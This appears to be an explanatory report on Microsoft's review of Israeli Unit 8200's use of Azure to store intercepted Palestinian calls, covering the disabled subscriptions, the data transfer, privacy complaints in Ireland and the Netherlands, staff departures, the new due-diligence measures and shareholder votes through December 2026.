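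A few hours after the arrests, Smith held a press conference in the same office. According to GeekWire, he said that the Guardian "did a fair job", and that Microsoft had found some of the newspaper's information false and some true, while much still needed testing. He did not say which parts were true, and the Covington review was less than two weeks old. He also said that the "vast majority" of Microsoft's work for the Israeli military was cybersecurity. He gave no figures, and records published in January had shown dozens of military units buying cloud and AI services and engineering support.

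### What the business records revealed

On 25 September Microsoft published a message from Smith to employees. He wrote that the review, though unfinished, had found evidence supporting "elements of The Guardian's reporting". The evidence included information about IMOD's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands. The reviewers had worked from business records such as financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, and had not opened any customer content.

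Investigators can learn a good deal about an archive from such records without opening it. Billing data can show how much a subscription holds and where, internal documents can identify the unit behind it, and emails can show what the engineers thought they were building. A bill for thousands of terabytes proves little by itself, but it is much stronger evidence alongside messages about an intelligence unit's audio files. Microsoft has not published the records, so outsiders cannot tell which ones persuaded the reviewers.

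Billing records and staff emails are much less likely to show whose calls the unit kept or what its officers did with them. In his message, Smith did not confirm the reports of arrests and air strikes. He thanked the Guardian, whose sources outside Microsoft had information the company could not access because of its privacy commitments to customers.

The evidence that the Covington review found reflects badly on the first review, which also relied on documents and interviews but found no breach of the terms of service. The privacy rule alone cannot explain the difference, because both reviews followed it.

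The Guardian's details must have helped Covington know where to look, but the first reviewers had leads too. According to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Reduces Israel’s Access to Cloud and AI Products*, a reprint of a later AP report, the AP had already reported on the use of Azure to process mass surveillance and had found internal Microsoft data linking several subscriptions to Unit 8200. Perhaps the first reviewers concentrated on targeting and did not treat surveillance as a possible breach in its own right. Employees in Israel may also have given them incomplete answers. The Covington review later examined conflicting loyalties among staff in Tel Aviv, according to sources quoted in *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry* (Davies and Abraham, 2026).

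### What Microsoft disabled, and what it left running

Microsoft disabled "specified IMOD subscriptions and their services", including particular storage and AI services, used by one unit. Smith did not name the unit, but Abraham (2025) identified it as Unit 8200, citing a letter to the ministry that the Guardian had seen. The Guardian's sources said Microsoft had told Israeli officials that the unit had violated the company's terms of service. Publicly, Smith said that Microsoft was taking steps "to ensure compliance" with the terms, but he did not explicitly say that IMOD had broken them.

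Other military units kept their services, and Smith said the decision did not affect Microsoft's cybersecurity work for Israel and other countries in the region. The AP asked how Microsoft would prevent the military from moving the surveillance to one of its hundreds of other subscriptions. Microsoft would not answer, and it would not confirm that Unit 8200 was involved.

The announcement also left unclear whether the decision covered OpenAI models. Smith referred only to "AI services and technologies" and did not mention OpenAI. GPT-4 could help process recorded calls, but so could other AI tools the military had bought, so Unit 8200 may have lost access to GPT-4 or only to other tools. Even if it lost GPT-4, the announcement did not prevent other units from continuing to buy it.

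### Where the recordings went

According to the Guardian's sources, Unit 8200 moved the recordings out of the Netherlands in early August, within days of the investigation's publication and before Microsoft acted. The sources said the unit planned to transfer them to the Amazon Web Services cloud platform. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the newspaper's request for comment.

Microsoft has since confirmed that the customer moved its data in August. In AFP's *Microsoft faces complaint in EU over Israeli surveillance data* (2025), a spokesperson calls this the customer's choice and says it "in no way impeded our investigation". That is plausible, since the reviewers had already ruled out opening the files. The move mattered more to European regulators, who might have wanted to examine the data stored in the Netherlands and Ireland.

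Campaigners allege that Microsoft made the transfer possible. The Irish Times' *Complaint filed against Microsoft Ireland alleging it facilitated mass processing* (2025) describes internal screenshots that purport to show the company raising the limits on how much data the ministry could move at once. The transfer allegedly began on 7 August, eight days before Microsoft announced the Covington review. Moving 8,000 terabytes in a week would require a steady rate of about 106 gigabits a second, so the unit could well have needed higher limits. Microsoft's reply, as the newspaper quotes it, does not address the limits.

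If Unit 8200 had already moved the recordings elsewhere, disabling the subscriptions did not deprive it of the archive and could only stop it from running the archive on those subscriptions again. An Israeli security official told the AP that the move would do "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the military. Officials had reason to play down the effect, but the claim is consistent with the reported transfer. Israel Hayom's *Microsoft cuts Unit 8200 off its cloud and AI services* (2025) said the analysis used to prepare strikes might become less efficient in the short term. Globes' *Microsoft blocks IDF Unit 8200 from using Azure* said that losing the ability to store the calls could harm Israel's security.

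### How strong a check on surveillance

As far as reporters knew, Microsoft was the first large American technology company to withdraw services from the Israeli military during the war. Hossam Nasr of No Azure for Apartheid called the decision a "significant and unprecedented win" but complained that most of the contract remained intact.

Amnesty International (2025) welcomed the decision the next day and asked Microsoft to investigate all its contracts and sales of surveillance and AI technology to Israel. It also called on other cloud providers to suspend sales that contributed to Israel's crimes under international law. Microsoft did far less than Amnesty asked. The Covington review concerned the Guardian's August allegations, and Smith announced no similar review of other units or systems, such as "Rolling Stone", which the January investigation had linked to Microsoft. Amazon's reported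 role shows why Amnesty addressed the whole industry, since a customer that can move its data to a competitor within days loses little when one company enforces its rules.

In *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role*, a Lawfare article, the legal scholar Yotam Berger (2025) is more impressed by the power Microsoft showed. He draws on Alan Rozenshtein's idea of technology companies as "surveillance intermediaries". Governments need these companies' help to watch people, and the companies can resist by changing their products, lobbying or going to court. Apple, for example, refused to unlock a mass shooter's iPhone for the FBI. Because Unit 8200 depended on Microsoft for storage, the company could also resist by cutting off the service. Berger argues that this matters because courts and internal watchdogs often defer to security agencies, especially in wartime.

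The case also shows that this check is weaker when the government is the customer. Apple was protecting its customers' privacy from a government, but the people under surveillance here had no contract with Microsoft. Microsoft's promise not to look at customer content therefore protected Unit 8200's archive from scrutiny. The system had been running for about three years when journalists described it, and Microsoft enforced its rule only afterward.

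Berger also doubts that companies are well placed to decide which surveillance is legitimate. He asks whether a company that objects to such a programme on Azure should also worry about governments using Word or Excel, and warns that security agencies may respond to such cut-offs by avoiding private providers, especially foreign ones.

The Israel Democracy Institute's *Microsoft's Kill Switch Over Israel's National Security* argues that Israel should build cloud capacity under its own control, or at least demand contracts that prevent foreign companies from switching off critical systems. In 2022, a Justice Ministry opinion had warned the government of a similar risk, that human rights laws in Europe could lead to orders restricting cloud services to Israel. Microsoft's own terms of service allowed it to disable the subscriptions without such an order. If Israel wins the contract guarantees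 that the institute recommends, a provider that discovers a similar archive may no longer be free to disable services.

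## October 2025 to December 2026: the end of the inquiry, new procedures and continuing complaints

### The shareholders' vote

When Microsoft disabled the subscriptions in September 2025, it kept the rest of IMOD's business, and human rights groups turned their attention to those remaining contracts. In a joint letter of 26 September, they asked what further steps the company would take to suspend its work for the Israeli military and government, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), one of the signatories. On 10 October, Human Rights Watch's *Palestine* (2025) made a similar appeal and cited a letter that several groups had first sent to Microsoft privately. According to Ynet's *Microsoft changes its human rights policy*, Human Rights Watch argued that the length of Israel's occupation of the Palestinian territories was a reason to examine the contracts closely.

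On 5 December, Microsoft's shareholders voted on the proposal for a report about the company's human rights due diligence. The board recommended rejecting it, along with five other shareholder proposals. Microsoft maintained that it already carried out such due diligence throughout its business, according to a second proposal published the following year by IPJC (2026), a Catholic peace and justice centre.

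A month before the vote, Microsoft gave shareholders some evidence that it was improving. Its *Additional Information Regarding 2025 Annual Shareholders Meeting* (2025) reproduces a 5 November email in which Smith told employees about a new channel for reporting concerns and a plan to strengthen the review of sensitive contracts. Microsoft filed the email with the US financial regulator because it concerned the subject of the proposal.

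Institutional Shareholder Services and Glass Lewis, which advise large investors on how to vote, disagreed about the proposal. ISS supported it, and GeekWire called that support rare for a first-time filing. Glass Lewis opposed it. JLens, an investment adviser affiliated with the Anti-Defamation League, said the proposal was aligned with the movement to boycott Israel, and the ADL said it was designed to target the country. The filers used Israel as their main example, but the report they requested would have covered misuse by any customer.

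The proposal failed with 26.34 per cent of the vote, with about 1.34 billion shares in favour and 3.74 billion against, according to Microsoft's official results (2025). Another proposal, about data centres in countries with poor human rights records, won 27.48 per cent. None of the other four proposals reached 14 per cent.

### Why servers in Europe were a legal risk

Two days before the vote, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) filed a complaint with Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which takes the lead on Microsoft because the company's European headquarters are in Ireland. Irish Legal News' *Irish data watchdog urged to investigate Microsoft's work for IDF* reports that ICCL represented a group that included Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank, and that the complaint relied partly on material from whistleblowers inside Microsoft.

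ICCL asked the regulator to investigate how Microsoft processed Israeli military and government data, and to stop any unlawful processing. Citing Microsoft employees, it also alleged that the company had helped remove evidence of surveillance from European data centres, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Helped Israel Hide Illegal Tracking, Activists Say* (2025). The Irish Times' *Complaint filed against Microsoft Ireland* (2025) reports that Microsoft disputed ICCL's claims about the effectiveness of its inquiries. The regulator said it was assessing the complaint.

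The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to companies operating in the EU wherever the people whose data they handle live. A Palestinian in Hebron can therefore have a complaint under European law if Microsoft stores recordings of his calls in the Netherlands. For some violations, regulators can impose fines of up to 4 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Microsoft's turnover is more than $280 billion, so the theoretical maximum fine is above $11 billion.

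Microsoft's share of the responsibility is less clear. The GDPR puts most duties on the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, which here would be the Israeli military or government. A company that only processes the data on a customer's instructions has some duties, but fewer. Microsoft can reasonably argue that this was its role. That argument would help it less against the allegation about removing evidence, because that allegation concerns Microsoft's own conduct.

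Amazon and Google have less of this problem in Israel. They agreed under the Nimbus contract to build data centres there so that government data would not come under foreign regulation. Microsoft lost that tender in 2021, and the Israeli military kept part of its data on Microsoft's European servers, according to Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* (May 2026).

### The departures at Microsoft Israel

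By spring 2026, Covington had finished its work, but Microsoft had not published the results. On 7 May, Access Now, Amnesty International, EFF, the American campaign group Fight for the Future and the Palestinian digital rights organisation 7amleh complained about this in a letter to Nadella and Smith. Access Now's *Joint letter to Microsoft regarding Israeli military use of Azure cloud* also points out that the company had not answered the questions from September. The organisations wanted Microsoft to release the findings, suspend business tied to serious human rights abuses and adopt safeguards against further harm.

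Around the same time, Microsoft announced that Alon Haimovich, the general manager of its Israeli subsidiary, would be "stepping down" at the end of the month after four years. The announcement praised the subsidiary's growth under his leadership. When The National asked for more, a public relations firm said Microsoft would not add to its statement.

Globes, by contrast, reported that Haimovich left after Microsoft's global management investigated the subsidiary's work with IMOD over concerns that the subsidiary had violated the company's code of ethics. An investigation team had travelled to Israel several weeks earlier to examine the sales department that handled the ministry. The team summoned Haimovich over a claim that local managers had not been fully open about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. Several managers in the subsidiary's governance department also left. Microsoft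 France took over running the Israeli business, which had previously reported to Dubai, until Microsoft could appoint a successor to Haimovich.

These accounts are compatible, since companies often announce forced departures as voluntary. Microsoft declined to respond to Globes and has not publicly confirmed the investigation of Haimovich. No Azure for Apartheid accused the company of scapegoating a few individuals. EFF welcomed the departure as a sign that breaking the company's human rights commitments could cost people their jobs. But Betty Gedlu and Cindy Cohn objected in EFF's *Microsoft Took a Step Toward Human Rights Accountability* (2026) that the public had to infer the connection.

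Globes also reported that the investigators looked at units other than Unit 8200 and found use that Microsoft considered a breach of its terms. This would matter more than anything about Haimovich, because Microsoft has publicly acted against only one unit. But Globes attributed its account of the findings to an unnamed source in the software market, which is weak support for such a serious claim.

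### How security clearances could keep headquarters uninformed

Microsoft's executives had already suspected that some staff in Israel put the military ahead of the company. Security clearances may offer a less damning explanation for the staff's silence. People cleared to see secret information usually commit an offence if they pass it to anyone without clearance, even their manager. An Israeli engineer who knew what Unit 8200 was storing might therefore have been unable to tell an American executive, or Covington's lawyers, without breaking Israeli law.

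If so, honest staff could have given reviewers incomplete answers, and replacing the subsidiary's managers would not solve the problem. Microsoft could refuse work that its headquarters is not allowed to understand, or insist that someone independent of the local sales team has the clearance to check it. The Institute for Human Rights and Business, a research organisation, is more certain that staff withheld information. Its *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026) concludes that the first review cleared Microsoft partly because "those who knew most told the least". That may be right, but Microsoft has not published what its staff told either review.

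### The summary of June 2026

On 4 June 2026 Microsoft published a five-page summary as its "final update". Microsoft wrote that Covington had completed its work after the September announcement and that its "factual findings remain the same". IMOD was still a customer for the same kinds of services that Microsoft had listed in May 2025.

Microsoft disclosed that it had discussed with IMOD the decision to disable services and had given the ministry an opportunity to show that its use complied with the terms. It did not report IMOD's reply, but it did not restore the services. Microsoft also wrote that, according to public reporting, IMOD "apparently planned" to move the data to a competitor. The wording was oddly tentative, since a Microsoft spokesperson had confirmed six months earlier that the customer moved its data in August 2025.

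In August 2025 Microsoft had promised to publish the review's factual findings, a promise it kept only in the narrowest sense. In June 2026 it essentially repeated its September 2025 announcement that there was evidence for "elements" of the Guardian's report. Microsoft did not say which elements Covington had confirmed, or whether it had found any to be false.

In the summary, Microsoft did not name Unit 8200 or say how much data the unit had stored, which AI services it had used or which employees had known about the project. Davies and Abraham (2026) pointed out in *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures* that the summary does not mention the departures in Israel.

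Microsoft also described the first review without repeating its May 2025 statement that it had found no evidence of harm. It may have left the statement out because it no longer stood by it, or because the second review concerned surveillance and added nothing about harm. Microsoft has not withdrawn the statement or explained how it fits with the accounts of sources who told the Guardian that officers used the archive to prepare air strikes.

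### The five measures

Covington had also suggested improvements to Microsoft's procedures. Microsoft said it was implementing them along with ideas of its own, but did not say which were Covington's. It grouped the changes into five areas.

| Measure | Failure it could address | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Better review of national security work before Microsoft signs a contract | Engineers helped to build a segregated area for an intelligence unit, apparently without headquarters establishing what it was for | Very little, unless Microsoft publishes its criteria or how often it refuses work |
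| A review of how Microsoft oversees security clearances outside the United States | Executives depended on local staff whose answers they could not verify | Almost nothing, because Microsoft named neither the countries nor the changes |
| Periodic reviews of acceptable use and national security policies | The archive operated for about three years, including the first part of the war, before Microsoft intervened | Changes to published policies, but not how Microsoft applies them to a customer |
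| More guidance for employees on acceptable use and when to raise questions | Engineers reportedly knew that the unit was moving audio files to Azure | Employees could describe the training, but its effect would be hard to measure |
| A channel for reporting concerns about technology | Workers who objected to the contracts had little confidence in the existing channels | That the channel exists, but not what Microsoft does with the reports |

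Two of these measures date from Smith's November 2025 email. The reporting channel, Trusted Technology Review, was already open then, and employees can use it anonymously. Microsoft said in November that it was working to strengthen the contract review process, and seven months later a team was still "developing ways to efficiently apply it". IMOD's own contract could be an early test of the process, as Globes reported that it was due for renewal at the end of 2026. Both sides reportedly wanted to continue on a smaller scale, after military computing units had moved much of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google.

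The periodic reviews may be less demanding than news reports suggested. Davies and Abraham, as well as Ynet, described them as checks on whether customers were following the acceptable use policy. Microsoft said it would review its policies "and their application", and help customers understand how its principles apply when circumstances change. This could include checking what a particular military unit does, but Microsoft did not commit to that. It did say that its human rights team would reconsider what should trigger additional due diligence and how staff should refer difficult cases to specialists.

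Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), a statement supporting the second shareholder proposal, argues that Microsoft's dismissal of four protesters in August 2025 may discourage other employees from reporting concerns. Some employees still use internal channels. IPJC's text cites ethics reports that staff filed about US Immigration and Customs Enforcement's use of Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft said it did not believe the agency was using the cloud for mass surveillance.

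The investors also complain that the measures have no deadlines. The only date Microsoft gave was for training on the reporting channel, which it would include in its annual company-wide course in the financial year that began in July 2026.

Microsoft still does not look at what customers store, which is a larger weakness. Its new procedures could help it ask better questions before it signs a contract and hear sooner from employees who know of misuse. But if a customer conceals its purpose and the local staff stay silent, Microsoft would probably still learn of a breach from journalists or a whistleblower.

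### The dispute over publication

Microsoft defends its confidentiality by citing its customers' privacy, which it calls a fundamental right. Hospitals, banks and governments are more likely to trust a cloud company that does not open their files or discuss them in public. This is a good reason for Microsoft not to read or publish IMOD's data, but it doesn't justify withholding most of the findings, which came from Microsoft's own business records.

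Microsoft may have other, unstated reasons. Its lawyers directed the review, and publishing their report could weaken the company's right to keep their advice confidential. It could also give material to the Irish regulator and anyone preparing a lawsuit. Customers might reasonably expect Microsoft not to disclose how much storage they buy, although the company could describe a breach of its rules without giving exact quantities.

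The critics want full publication because they can't otherwise judge whether the problem is over. Investor Advocates for Social Justice points out that Microsoft did not explain its methods in detail or say whether the military had used the surveillance data to choose targets in Gaza. Microsoft also did not discuss compensation or other remedies for the people affected. EFF wanted to know exactly which services Microsoft had suspended and what safeguards applied to the rest. Microsoft could answer many of these questions in a report that leaves out employees' names and sensitive military details.

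Some critics have overstated what Microsoft admitted. IPJC claims that in June 2026 the company confirmed that the military had stored mass surveillance data on its cloud. Microsoft had confirmed less than that, but such misunderstandings are likely because it did not specify which parts of the Guardian's report it had evidence for.

IHRB judged Microsoft's conduct more favourably. It thought Microsoft had acted more consistently with its own standards and with international expectations than Palantir, an American data analysis company that openly supports the Israeli military. But it noted that outside journalism, rather than objections from its staff, had prompted Microsoft to act.

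### The Dutch complaint about a permit app

On 7 December 2026 the campaign group Ekō and The Rights Forum, a Dutch human rights organisation, asked the Dutch Data Protection Authority to investigate Microsoft. Their complaint concerns Al Munasseq, an Israeli government app that Palestinians in the West Bank use to apply for permits to enter Israel and East Jerusalem for work, medical care, prayer or family visits. To prove they have returned, permit holders must send a selfie with their phone's location service switched on, according to *Israëlische apartheids-app voor Palestijnen draait op Nederlandse Microsoft-servers*, an article on Joop, a Dutch broadcaster's opinion site.

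The groups submitted internal documents from a Microsoft whistleblower. Politico reviewed them and reported that they link the app to data at Microsoft's centre in Middenmeer, north of Amsterdam, according to i24NEWS's *Microsoft faces Dutch privacy complaint over alleged Israeli surveillance of Palestinians* (2026). Amnesty International's Security Lab, which investigates digital surveillance, also examined the documents. Its technologist Nimrod Adam found that Microsoft's Dutch servers consistently processed requests for functions ranging from surveillance to authentication (checking a user's identity).

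This is fairly strong evidence that important parts of the app run in the Netherlands, but weaker evidence of what the Israeli authorities do with the information. The groups allege that the app collects more data than it needs, possibly including fingerprints and facial recognition data, and shares it with Israeli intelligence services. They also say the permissions the app requests could allow it to track people around the clock. According to Federalna's *Grupe za ljudska prava optužuju Microsoft da omogućava izraelski nadzor Palestinaca* (2026), they presented such capabilities as high risks rather than proven uses.

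Microsoft's spokesperson said that the company took the allegations seriously, would look into them and would answer any questions from regulators directly. The spokesperson added that Microsoft does not monitor its customers' workloads, for data protection reasons, but that all customers must follow its terms. Yakın Doğu Haber's *Sızdırılan belgeler Microsoft'un İsrail'in gözetleme altyapısındaki rolünü ortaya çıkardı* (2026) reports that the company also repeated that it does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

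Microsoft should have known about the app already, because ICCL had named it in the Irish complaint a year earlier and alleged that Azure hosted critical components, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *ICCL files Gaza complaint against Microsoft*. Microsoft had six months to examine the allegation before it published its June summary, which doesn't mention the app. Ekō and The Rights Forum asked the Dutch authority to work with the Irish regulator, which suggests that the earlier case was still open.

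The Dutch case may also be easier to investigate than the phone-call archive. Unit 8200's recordings had reportedly left the Netherlands before any regulator could examine them, but the groups describe an app that is still in use. Regulators could examine how it works and where its data goes if they act before the Israeli government moves it too.

### The second legal warning and the 2026 annual meeting

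On the same day, a coalition including the Abolitionist Law Center, Tech Justice Law and the European Legal Support Center sent Microsoft a second warning letter. They argued that there was a credible basis to conclude that Microsoft's Israeli contracts contributed to genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity in Gaza. Tech Justice Law's *Microsoft's Continued Provision of Products and Services* (2026) lists their demands, which include a full report on the Unit 8200 findings, an independent investigation of every Israeli government contract that may contribute to serious violations, and an end to any services that could contribute to such violations.

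Many of the same groups had written a year earlier that Microsoft risked civil and criminal liability for aiding and abetting crimes, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *International law experts caution Microsoft of potential civil and criminal liability*. The letters are not lawsuits, and no court has accepted their conclusions about Microsoft. But they could matter in a later case, because liability for helping someone commit a crime often depends on what the helper knew, and two detailed warnings would make it harder for Microsoft to claim it did not know.

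The coalition timed the second letter for the evening before Microsoft's annual meeting on 8 December, where shareholders were due to vote again on a proposal for a report about human rights due diligence. Its 56 filers together held more than $300 million in shares, almost four times as much as the previous year's group. They kept their request and added American immigration enforcement to their examples.
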